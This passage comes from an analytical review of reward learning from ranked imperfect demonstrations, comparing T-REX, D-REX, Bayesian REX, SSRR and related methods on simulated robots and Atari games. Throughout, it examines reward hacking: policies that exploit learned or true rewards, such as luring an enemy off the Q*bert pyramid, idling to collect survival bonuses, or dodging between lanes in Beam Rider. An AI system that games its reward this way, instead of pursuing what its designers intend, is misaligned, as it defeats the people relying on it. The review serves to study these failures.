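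They are right by the ground-truth reward, since it ignores posture and the robot went faster. But the same nine runs, with the same ranking, could have come from a person who wanted a fast robot and could only make it crawl, or from one who wanted the robot to stay close to the ground. The first person would probably be disappointed, because PPO trained on the true reward traveled more than four times as far, while the second would be pleased.

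The crawl has at least two possible causes. The learned reward may be high for crawling itself, because low body positions or certain leg angles became more common with rank as speed increased. Or the reward may depend mainly on speed, and PPO may have converged on a fast crawl without finding anything better. PPO got past crawling when it trained on the true reward, which supports the first explanation. But the much better runs in the stage 1 plot received higher predicted returns, which supports the second.

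A researcher could help decide between these explanations by using the learned reward to score the policy that PPO learned from the true reward. If that policy scored higher than the crawling policy, the learned reward would already favor the better behavior, so the fault would lie in the training.

### A retest of HalfCheetah

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made this comparison in HalfCheetah with their own learned rewards. They trained an expert on the true reward and recorded runs in which it took a random action between 0 and 100 percent of the time. They fitted rewards to comparisons between these runs, using datasets of three sizes, and trained a policy on each learned reward. In the table, "learner" is a policy trained on a learned reward and "expert" is the policy trained on the true reward.

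| Comparisons | Validation accuracy | Learned return: learner / expert | True return: learner / expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 99.3% | 684 / 676 | 2,968 / 3,447 |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 |

Each learned reward has its own scale, so the learned returns are comparable only within a row. The reward learned from the small dataset gave the learner a higher return than the expert, although the learner earned less than half the expert's true return. That reward still ordered 97.1 percent of the validation pairs correctly. The reward learned from the medium dataset gave the two policies almost equal returns, and the learner's true return was fairly close to the expert's.

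The large dataset produced a poor learner for a different reason. Under the reward learned from it, the expert's return was more than four times the learner's, so a policy that maximized this reward would have scored much higher. Tien and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning and expect that more careful tuning and longer training would help. Without the learned returns, the low true return of 1,237 would look like evidence of a bad reward.

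Tien and colleagues consider the medium and large results consistent with T-REX's success in HalfCheetah. They attribute these results to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends essentially on forward velocity, which the network receives directly as input. In the other tasks they studied, more data did not fix the learned reward.

The retest does not measure extrapolation, because the training data included runs by the fully trained expert with no random actions. This makes the small-dataset result more worrying, since its 780 comparisons, drawn from 40 runs, covered the whole range from random to expert behavior and the learned reward still scored the worse policy higher. The nine runs in T-REX's first stage covered only the bottom of that range. But T-REX also had two safeguards, the control penalty and the average of five networks, so the retest does not show that T-REX's stage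 1 reward had the same error.

### High scores without an accurate reward

*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) later used T-REX rewards in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on a fixed set of recorded runs. It labeled the runs with a T-REX reward and trained policies on them. On medium-quality Hopper data, the policy scored 80.3 on a normalized scale, compared with 59.3 for a policy trained on the true reward. The gain on HalfCheetah was smaller, from 48.2 to 55.1.

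The learned reward cannot have described the goal better than the true reward, because the true reward determined the scores. Sestini and colleagues found that in these two cases the training algorithm predicted future learned rewards more accurately than future true rewards. In HalfCheetah, rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one also improved the policy. For each dataset, their main results use the best of four settings that differ in how many runs they ranked. On mixed-quality data for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, even the best setting scored 52.7, compared with 78.1 for the true reward.

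Offline algorithms can do well on some of these datasets with an uninformative reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in the data with the average reward. The return was 1,193 on medium-quality Hopper data, compared with 1,152 for the true reward, and 3,984 in HalfCheetah, compared with 4,096. Many offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behavior, so they learn a decent policy from decent recordings even when the reward contains no information. But in a maze task with recordings of trips to many different places, the constant reward gave only 30.5, compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

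The original T-REX experiments are less open to this objection. Their policies learned by trial and error in the simulator, and nothing in the training kept them close to the demonstrations. The control penalty does not reward movement, so the distance HalfCheetah covered depended on what the network had learned from the ranking.

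## Atari games where reward correlation and score disagree

HalfCheetah's reward network received forward speed as an input, whereas an Atari reward network works from the pixels on the screen, and a player can earn points in several ways. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games and again plotted predicted returns against true returns, using the game score as the ground-truth reward. The correlation was weaker in three of the games. In one of those three, the policy scored zero, and in another it scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration.

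### Seven games out of eight

The demonstrations again came from checkpoints of a PPO agent, with 12 full recordings per game ranked by score. The researchers masked the score and the number of remaining lives so that the reward network could not read them. They trained a new PPO policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames. The table gives the average score from the best of three training runs, which probably overstates the method's performance a little.

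| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Match between predicted and true returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | Accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | Accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | Accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | Accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | Accurate |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | Weaker |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | Weaker |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Weaker |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, but a weak demonstrator is easier to beat. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined much better demonstrations than T-REX had with thousands of preference labels collected during training. Its policy scored 4,100 in Beam Rider, more than T-REX did, but this counts as a failure to extrapolate because its best demonstration had scored 19,844.

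Two choices in T-REX's training tend to reward long games regardless of what happens in them. When Brown and colleagues paired snippets from two games, the snippet from the better game never started earlier than the other, which encourages the network to predict higher rewards as a game goes on. They also passed each predicted reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before giving it to PPO. Every additional step of play therefore earned a positive reward.

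### Q\*bert and the enemy at the edge

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colors, while being chased by enemies such as a snake called Coily. Brown and colleagues found that the T-REX policy scored by repeatedly getting Coily to jump off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. A D-REX policy scored 22,543.8, while the best demonstration scored 850. Brown and colleagues attribute the D-REX score to a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points, and they exclude Q\*bert from D-REX's average improvement in Atari games.

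Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, had found two such exploits the year before. They trained networks with evolution strategies, which make random changes to a network and build on the changes that raise the score. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* quotes their account. In one solution, the player stops trying to complete the level, waits until an enemy is right beside it, and jumps off the platform so that the enemy follows. The player loses a life, but the points for killing the enemy earn it back, so the player can keep repeating the trick. The other solution uses a bug that the player triggers by completing the first level and then jumping between platforms, apparently at random. The best of three five-hour training runs averaged 263,242 points. According to BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic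 Q\*bert Atari video game*, no human player is believed to have found these tricks.

Those networks were trained on the game score, not a learned reward, so even a perfect copy of the ground-truth reward would encourage the exploits. If the demonstrator did not want these exploits, part of the problem is using the score as a stand-in for intent.

Whether a demonstrator would want the T-REX policy depends on the demonstrator's goal. Someone who wanted the highest possible score would be delighted with it, but someone who was trying to clear the pyramid, and was bad at it, would see the policy doing something else. Games that end at 800 points or fewer probably don't show which goal the demonstrator had, because at that level clearing more cubes is also a good way to score more.

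The learned reward looks closer to the second person's aim. Brown and colleagues searched a set of recorded games for the frames with the highest predicted reward, and the top result came from the game's second level. The network's output depended mostly on the cubes. So the policy may have settled on Coily for a reason largely unrelated to points, such as the extra lives, which prolong the game and let it collect more learned reward.

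### Pong and the advantage of a close game

T-REX's result in Pong counts as a success, although its learned reward was wrong. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the true return is the player's points minus the opponent's. Brown and colleagues report that the learned reward overfitted to the demonstrations and gave higher values to longer games without a significant win or loss.

The scoring rules may explain why such a reward fits poor demonstrations. A game with final margin m lasts 42 − |m| points, so a player who loses by 21 plays 21 points, one who loses by 6 plays 36, and one who loses by 2 plays 40. Longer games therefore tend to be better games among losing players, but the relation reverses among winning players. A win by 14 takes 28 points, and a perfect win takes 21, the same as the worst possible defeat. So length behaves much like speed in the runner example. T-REX's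 average score of −2.0 is close to what a reward for length alone would produce. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained several networks that reached a perfect 21.

The D-REX demonstrator won by an average of 3.7 points, and by 14 in its best game. The D-REX policy lost by an average of 9.5, and by 21 in its worst game, while a policy that just copied the demonstrator won by an average of 8.6. A preference for long games would explain why the D-REX policy stopped winning, but not why it lost by so much, so the learned reward or the training probably had other faults.

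*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a similar failure in Pong. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They explain that an agent meets different situations as it improves, so a reward fitted to the early ones captures only part of the goal. They therefore keep collecting comparisons during training, whereas T-REX and D-REX keep the learned reward fixed.

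### Hero

In Hero, the player moves through a maze, blowing up walls, destroying enemies and rescuing people. The average demonstration scored 6,742. A method that only copied the demonstrator scored 2,167, and T-REX scored 0. Brown and colleagues suspect that T-REX failed because of poor extrapolation and the game's greater complexity.

The network sensibly predicted the lowest reward for a frame in which a bomb killed the player instead of destroying a wall. A policy that never sets off a bomb avoids this outcome but also leaves the walls standing, which may be part of what went wrong. Comparing this policy's return under the learned reward with that of the 13,235-point demonstration, as Tien and colleagues did for the learner and expert in HalfCheetah, would help show whether the reward or the training was at fault.

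### One point for every step

D-REX uses the same sigmoid as T-REX, and Brown and colleagues worried that a survival bonus might explain its results. So they trained PPO the same way with a constant reward of +1 per step, which contains no information about the demonstrations.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 |
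| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801.0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX did better than the constant reward in every game except Pong. The most convincing cases are the racing game Enduro and the submarine game Seaquest, because a player can prolong either game indefinitely by doing nothing. The constant reward produced almost no points in these two games, so D-REX must have learned something about how to play.

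The other games are weaker evidence than they first appear. The constant reward also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, and the average demonstration in Space Invaders. By the D-REX paper's definition, a reward that ignores the demonstrator extrapolated beyond the demonstrator in four of the seven games. In Q\*bert, the constant reward reached about three-quarters of D-REX's score, and the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of D-REX's results (7,434). In Beam Rider, it scored well above T-REX's 3,335.7.

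D-REX also had some help. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and that the policy sometimes stayed at the start screen and accumulated this bonus. They fixed this by adding four recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them below all the others. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the games, which is reasonable but came from the researchers, like the control penalty in the robot tasks.

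### Human players and human judges

All of these demonstrators were programs. Brown and colleagues also ran T-REX on recordings of novice human players from a public collection, choosing 12 recordings for each game and ranking them by score.

| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 875 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000.2 |
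| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 550.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

T-REX outscored the best player in three of the five games. Like Hero, the two games where it failed involve finding a way through a maze while balancing objectives such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. These results show that T-REX does not depend on the regular habits of an agent trained with PPO.

In another test, people supplied the rankings. The researchers showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of the original PPO recordings, along with a short description of the game's goal. They collected six answers per pair, kept the most common one, and dropped pairs where the answers tied or the most common one was "Not Sure". This left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs in each game. The workers' choices agreed with the score in 58.6 percent of those pairs in Enduro, the lowest rate, and 88.1 percent in Breakout,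 the highest.

T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed in Enduro, where the labels were not much better than guesses, but in the other games the accuracy of the rankings predicted the result poorly. T-REX scored −13.0 in Pong with rankings that were 79.6 percent accurate. It scored 3,457.2 in Beam Rider with rankings that were 63 percent accurate, slightly more than with the correct ranking. In Q\*bert, it scored 66,082 with rankings that were 75.9 percent accurate, about twice its score with the correct ones. The less accurate rankings probably did not convey the goal better. Once a policy has found a repeatable trick, its score probably depends mainly on how reliably it can carry out the trick.

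In the accuracy figures, every disagreement with the score also counts as a mistake. Some workers may have clicked at random, as Brown and colleagues point out. Others may have preferred a lower-scoring game because the player seemed more skillful, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Uncertainty as a warning

A single learned reward doesn't show where it is unreliable. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tried to solve this problem in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* with Bayesian REX, which finds many rewards that fit the ranking. A network first learns 64 features of the screen, partly from the ranking and partly from other tasks, such as predicting which action led from one frame to the next. The features then stay fixed, and each reward is a weighted sum of them.

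The method draws 200,000 sets of weights, favoring those that explain the ranking well under the Bradley–Terry model. To evaluate a policy, the researchers measure its average feature totals once and multiply them by each set of weights to get the policy's return under every sampled reward. They report the mean of these returns and the 5th percentile, the value that 95 percent of them exceed. A high mean with a very low 5th percentile indicates that the ranking isn't enough to determine how good the policy is.

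The experiments used the five games in which T-REX's rewards had extrapolated accurately. In each game, they evaluated four PPO checkpoints of mostly increasing skill and a policy that does nothing. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, doing nothing keeps the game running until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps. The table shows some of the results. The policy "trained on learned reward" was trained with PPO on the most probable of the sampled rewards.

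| Game and policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, last checkpoint | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, first checkpoint | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained on learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Seaquest, last checkpoint | 887.6 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
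| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

Across the four Beam Rider checkpoints, the correlation between the mean predicted return and the true score is 0.998. Including the policy that does nothing lowers the correlation to −0.13. The 5th percentile of the predicted return makes that policy easy to detect, because some of the sampled rewards penalize it heavily.

In Breakout, the warning flagged the wrong policy, because the 5th percentile was far lower for the policy that scored 401 than for the one that did nothing. Brown and colleagues suggest this happened because the best demonstration had scored only 32, so the ranking left open the possibility that the player should hit only the lower rows of bricks. This kind of uncertainty can show that a policy has left the range of the demonstrations, but not whether the demonstrator would approve of what it does there.

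In Seaquest, the do-nothing policy had by far the highest mean and also the highest 5th percentile, so there was no warning of the exploit. Adding one recording of that policy, ranked last, corrected the order. In Breakout, correcting the order took two added recordings, one of the 401-point policy ranked first and one of the do-nothing policy ranked last. These repairs take little effort, but someone has to notice the exploit and judge it.

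Bayesian REX also ranked two Space Invaders games in the wrong order, apparently because the player survived longer in the lower-scoring one. One of the researchers played the first game hiding behind a barrier without firing, and the second shooting at only two columns of aliens. The first scored 0 and the second 315, but their mean predicted returns were 83.0 and 56.2. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps, the predicted returns were 32.4 and 34.6, which is the right order by a small margin.

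Other ways of estimating uncertainty did not solve the problem. An ensemble of five T-REX networks gave the do-nothing policy the lowest mean return in all five games, but in Breakout it also rated the 401-point policy below a checkpoint that scored about 2. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to produce varied predictions, often failed to flag the do-nothing policy.

Another test used an exploit that an earlier version of Bayesian REX had produced in Beam Rider. The policy alternates between moving left and right, keeping the ship between two lanes of enemy fire so it survives for a very long time. Brown and colleagues compared its first 2,000 steps with those of two other policies.

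| Beam Rider policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the true score | 2,135.2 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| PPO trained on the Bayesian REX reward | 649.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Left-right exploit | 2.2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |

Bayesian REX correctly ranked the exploit policy last, but that policy had been optimized for an older reward. Bayesian REX overrated the policy that PPO had optimized for the current reward. This second policy averages more than 5,000 points over whole games, but in these 2,000 steps it scored less than a third as much as the policy trained on the true score. Even so, the 5th percentile of its predicted return was higher than the mean predicted return of the policy trained on the true score.

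## Rankings made by adding noise

D-REX can start from a single unranked recording because it ranks runs by how much noise was added to a copy of the demonstrator. But the demonstrator never states that one run is better than another, so the idea of improvement comes from the method's designers.

### From one recording to a ranking

For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues recorded one run of 1,000 steps by a partly trained PPO agent. They then took these steps:

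1. They trained a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, a technique known as behavioral cloning.
2. They ran the clone with noise. At noise level ε, the robot takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the clone's action otherwise. Twenty levels between 0 and 1, with five runs each, gave 100 runs.
3. They ranked every run with less noise above every run with more.
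4. They cut the runs into snippets of at most 50 steps and fitted three reward networks with the pairwise ranking loss, using 5,000 pairs for each. They skipped pairs whose noise levels were less than 0.3 apart.
5. They averaged the three networks and trained a new policy on the result with PPO.

The reasoning is that a feature that becomes rarer as noise increases is probably good, one that becomes more common is probably bad, and one that stays the same probably doesn't matter. In effect, behavior counts as better the further it is from random. This is a sensible guess for a robot that walks badly, since random joint movements rarely take it anywhere.

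Brown and colleagues support the guess by counting mistakes. If the clone picks the best action with probability β in every state and has many actions to choose from, it makes about T(1 − β(1 − ε)) mistakes in T steps at noise level ε. With β at 0.7, it makes about 300 mistakes in 1,000 steps without noise, 650 at a noise level of 0.5, and 1,000 when every action is random.

The calculation requires β to be the same in every state, which rules out a demonstrator who always gets one situation wrong. In that situation β is 0, and noise can only help. With four possible actions, for instance, a random choice is right a quarter of the time. D-REX still ranks the noisier run lower. In Brown and colleagues' tests, though, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* warns that this may not hold in more complex domains.

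### A mistake the demonstrator always makes

Even a completely correct ranking can lead D-REX to reward a mistake. Suppose a person steers a delivery robot down a corridor and scrapes it along the wall the whole way. The person wants to cover distance and dislikes the scraping, so the true return is one point per meter minus half a point per second of scraping. D-REX clones the person's driving and adds noise, which makes the robot wander, so it touches the wall less.

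| Ten-second run | Meters | Seconds of scraping | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without noise | 10 | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| Half the actions random | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| All actions random | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Clean run, never recorded | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The learned reward gives 1 point per meter and 0.9 points per second of scraping. If both weights start at zero, the first step of training on the three runs, with and without noise, raises them in this ratio, because the less noisy run in each pair contains more of both features. The reward puts all three runs in the right order, and the returns it gives them have a correlation of 0.97 with the true returns. But it gives the clean run, which the person would like best, only about half the return of the scraping run.

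As with leaning and distance in the hopping robot, no pair of runs separates scraping from driving. More noisy runs of the same clone would mostly repeat the pattern. A person could correct this by ranking the clean run first, but D-REX doesn't use human rankings. Occasional random scrapes would be less of a problem, because noise might not make them rarer.

### Hopper and HalfCheetah

The table gives ground-truth returns, with standard deviations in parentheses. For each result, Brown and colleagues reported the training run with the highest ground-truth return out of three.

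| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning alone | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 (1,574.2) | 943.8 (208.4) | 2,700.2 (692.3) |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 (96.1) | −115.9 (179.8) | 85.2 (86.0) |

In Hopper, D-REX's average was 77 percent above the best demonstration, but the standard deviation was about three-quarters of that average, so many individual runs probably did worse than the best demonstration. GAIL, which only imitates, did better than D-REX. It also beat the demonstrator in the T-REX experiments on Hopper.

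The HalfCheetah result is stronger evidence. D-REX earned more than five times the demonstrator's return, while cloning and GAIL both earned less than the demonstrator. The task also suits the noise assumption, because random joint movements disrupt running. Forward speed, which makes up most of the true reward, therefore falls as noise rises.

### How much harm the noise does

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. For example, three runs might have low, medium and high noise, with the predicted returns of the cleanest and noisiest fixed at 4 and 0. If the middle run's predicted return is 2, both gaps are 2, and the losses from comparing it with the other two runs add up to about 0.25. If it is 3, the gaps are 1 and 3, and the losses add up to about 0.36,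 because narrowing one gap raises the loss more than widening the other lowers it.

Chen and colleagues prove that the minimum always lies halfway, at r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. By their argument, D-REX would give the middle run the same return whether its noise level was 1 or 50 percent, as long as the other two were at 0 and 100 percent.

That example overstates the problem. The proof assumes the returns can vary independently, but a reward network computes each return by adding up the rewards of individual states. A robot with 1 percent noise probably visits nearly the same states as one with none. D-REX's robot experiments also skipped pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, so they would not have compared 0 with 1 percent. But the loss contains no information about how much harm a given amount of noise does.

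To measure that harm, Chen and colleagues trained agents to a high level in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, then added noise. The true returns closely followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

Here η is the noise level. The parameter c sets the height of the curve, y₀ moves it up or down, x₀ sets the noise level where it is steepest, and k sets how steep it is. The average R², a measure of fit whose maximum is 1, was 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. The sigmoid's four adjustable parameters give it an advantage in fitting the data. The agents were also good at their tasks. A poor demonstrator has less performance to lose, so its curve may look different.

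Their method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, along with a reward that helps tell the demonstrator's behavior from the policy's. SSRR adds noise to this policy, scores the noisy runs with the AIRL reward, and fits the sigmoid to the scores. It then trains a new reward network to minimize

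(Σ R(s, a) − σ(η))²,

the squared difference between a run's predicted return and the curve's value at that noise level. A snippet that covers a tenth of a run gets a tenth of the target. The curve smooths out AIRL's errors on individual runs.

AIRL mainly learns to score behavior close to its current policy, so its scores for noisy runs may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds up to 25 percent noise to some of the policy's runs during training and reweights the sampled actions to correct for it. This trains the reward network on a wider range of states, but SSRR also uses the network to score runs with much more than 25 percent noise.

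D-REX assumes that more noise makes behavior worse, and SSRR estimates how much worse, but it bases the estimate on a reward that AIRL fits to the demonstrator's own behavior. In the corridor example, AIRL would probably treat scraping as something that distinguishes the demonstrator from other policies. The sigmoid would then describe how quickly noise removes both the driving and the scraping, and SSRR would provide no more basis than D-REX for separating them.

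### What the correlations compare

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on noisy runs from Noisy-AIRL, ordinary AIRL and the kind of cloned policy D-REX normally uses. Each figure is the average correlation between learned and ground-truth returns over five trials.

| Task | Noisy-AIRL runs: SSRR / D-REX | AIRL runs: SSRR / D-REX | Cloned runs: SSRR / D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 / 0.860 | 0.917 / 0.895 | 0.883 / 0.845 |
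| Hopper | 0.940 / 0.880 | 0.813 / 0.797 | −0.050 / −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 / 0.199 | 0.615 / 0.335 | 0.649 / 0.621 |

The paper gives two sets of D-REX baselines. Its introduction compares SSRR's results with 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621, while its results section uses 0.845, −0.023 and 0.621, the figures from cloned runs. The 0.854 looks like a typo for 0.845, and the 0.797 for Hopper comes from AIRL runs. D-REX averages about 0.76 with the introduction's figures and 0.48 with the results section's.

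The source of the noisy runs mattered a lot. In Hopper, neither method learned anything useful from cloned runs, but both did well with Noisy-AIRL runs. SSRR's regression made the largest difference in Ant, where the two methods scored 0.970 and 0.199 after learning from the same Noisy-AIRL runs.

Chen and colleagues also turned off the rule that ends a Hopper or Ant run when the robot falls. With that rule, longer runs almost always have higher returns, so even a constant reward of +1 per step would correlate almost perfectly with the ground truth. Turning the rule off makes their correlations more informative.

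The test runs came from one agent per task, saved every 1,000 steps as it trained on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning method. The demonstrations came from a partly trained version of the same agent, so a high correlation shows only that the learned reward can track this agent's progress.

### Choosing which reward to optimize

The policies trained on these rewards did much better than the demonstrations. The table shows their ground-truth returns.

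| Task | Number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For each method and task, Chen and colleagues learned five rewards and trained the policy on the one that correlated best with the ground-truth reward. They did this for both methods, so it doesn't obviously favor SSRR. But a real user has no ground-truth reward and would have to choose another way, perhaps by how well each learned reward fits the noisy runs. The results therefore show how well SSRR can perform with a well-chosen reward, rather than how well a user should expect it to perform with a typical one.

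The follow-up paper *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) shows that the correlation can reveal little about the eventual policy. It points out two weaknesses of noise. Noise added while the robot is idle does little harm, and random behavior isn't the worst possible behavior. For example, a HalfCheetah that acts randomly stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backward gets even less reward.

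Their method, S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression), creates worse policies by training AIRL with fewer demonstrations, with smaller networks, or with a stronger penalty on the policy network's weights. The procedure is otherwise the same as in SSRR. The researchers again optimized the reward with the best correlation from each set of trials.

| Task and method | Average correlation | Policy's true return |
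|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,021.6 |
| HalfCheetah, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968.3 |
| HalfCheetah, SSRR | 0.941 | 2,853 |
| HalfCheetah, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 572.8 |
| Ant, SSRR | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| Ant, fewer demonstrations | 0.941 | 955.9 |
| Ant, smaller networks | 0.816 | 943.9 |
| Ant, weight penalty | 0.741 | 951.5 |

In HalfCheetah, the correlations of 0.941 and 0.936 are practically the same, but one policy earned five times as much as the other. The worse one earned less than half the best demonstration's return of 1,246.2. The SSRR figures come from the earlier paper, which used different demonstrations, so this comparison is only approximate. Comparisons among the S3RR variants don't have that problem.

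All three S3RR policies in Ant earned less than the demonstrations' average of 1,297.6. Their returns differ by only 12 points, although the correlations range from 0.741 to 0.941. The returns are close to the 1,000 points that Ant gives for staying upright, so all three policies may have learned to stand almost still. Chen and colleagues suggest that the lower correlations may explain the failure but leave the cause to future work.

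Using the new kinds of damage also requires assumptions about how the resulting policies rank. Chen and colleagues found that AIRL performed well with penalty coefficients of 1 and 100 but behaved randomly with a coefficient of 10. S3RR would still rank the policy trained with 10 between the other two.

### A table tennis stroke

SSRR's test on a real robot comes closer to a human demonstrator's aim, because the goal was a topspin stroke rather than a reward built into a simulator. Chen and colleagues guided a robot arm by hand through five strokes, which sent the ball narrowly over the net, slowly and with little spin. A machine fed every ball at the same speed and angle. To create worse strokes, they added random noise to each joint's speed, at nine levels.

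| Measure | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return speed (pixels per second) | 122.76 | 107.13 | 161.97 |
| Downward acceleration (pixels per second²) | 318.99 | 331.04 | 363.57 |
| Learned SSRR reward | 61.83 | 73.73 | 86.26 |

The SSRR strokes were 32 percent faster than the five demonstrations, and the ball dropped more sharply, which indicates more topspin. Both differences were statistically significant. But the comparison uses 10 successful SSRR strokes, and the policy succeeded only 75 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the human demonstrator would succeed over a longer series. If each failed stroke counted as a speed of zero, SSRR's average would be about 121, slightly below the demonstrations' average.

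Chen and colleagues list speed, spin and getting the ball over the net as the three parts of a good topspin shot. Speed and spin are therefore reasonable but incomplete measures of what the demonstrators wanted. Someone practicing a winning shot might accept missing one attempt in four, while someone trying to keep a rally going would probably prefer the slower stroke. The researchers did not have anyone judge the strokes as a whole.

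The AIRL strokes scored significantly higher than the demonstrations under the learned reward, although AIRL's average return speed was lower and its policy succeeded only 20 percent of the time. Something about the arm's movement other than speed or reliability must have raised the score.

### Replacing noise with other signs of quality

*SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) keeps SSRR's regression but replaces the noise level with a measure of coordination. Skilled movements often use joints in regular combinations, so a few patterns can describe them well. SynIL gives a short stretch of movement a higher score when fewer patterns are needed to describe it accurately. It also adds a bonus for variation, because a motionless robot would otherwise score very well.

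Tanaka and colleagues trained policies offline on recorded runs of varying quality. The Hopper results show that correlation and performance can be only loosely related. The returns below are normalized.

| Hopper recordings | Reward correlation | Cloning | SynIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium quality | 0.953 | 54.4 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| Low to medium quality | 0.531 | 14.4 | 99.9 | 66.5 |
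| Medium to high quality | 0.872 | 51.4 | 80.9 | 2.2 |

The case with the highest correlation had the only policy that did worse than cloning, and the case with the lowest had the best policy. SynIL beat training on the true reward in two of the three cases, so the offline training method had a large effect of its own. Tanaka and colleagues caution against concluding that coordination is a more correct goal than the true reward.

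They also tested SynIL on recordings of six people with different levels of skill controlling a simulated robot arm. The success rate rose from 56.7 percent with cloning to 94.0 percent with SynIL in one task, and from 24.0 to 49.3 percent in another. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had used the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d data to tune the bonus for variation, based on its correlation with the true reward. They also acknowledge that "a repetitive failure can be strongly coordinated", which is another form of the corridor problem.

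In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) rank runs by added noise, as D-REX does, but check the rankings against a goal that a person has defined. Their task is capture-the-flag between teams of simulated boats, and the score is the team's captures minus the opponent's. If the less noisy run in a pair has a lower score or a worse outcome, they drop the pair. They also train the reward to be higher at the end of a win than at the start of a game, and lower at the end of a loss. This gives the reward information about the goal that noise alone can't provide, but it requires a goal that someone can write down.

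In a plot, SPLASH's predicted returns followed the true returns more closely than D-REX's did, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Crowley and colleagues also held three games with real boats on the Charles River, which ended in one win, one loss and one draw. The boats used the policy cloned from human players, not one trained on the learned reward, so the games don't test that reward, although Crowley and colleagues take them as evidence that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for tasks of real-world complexity.

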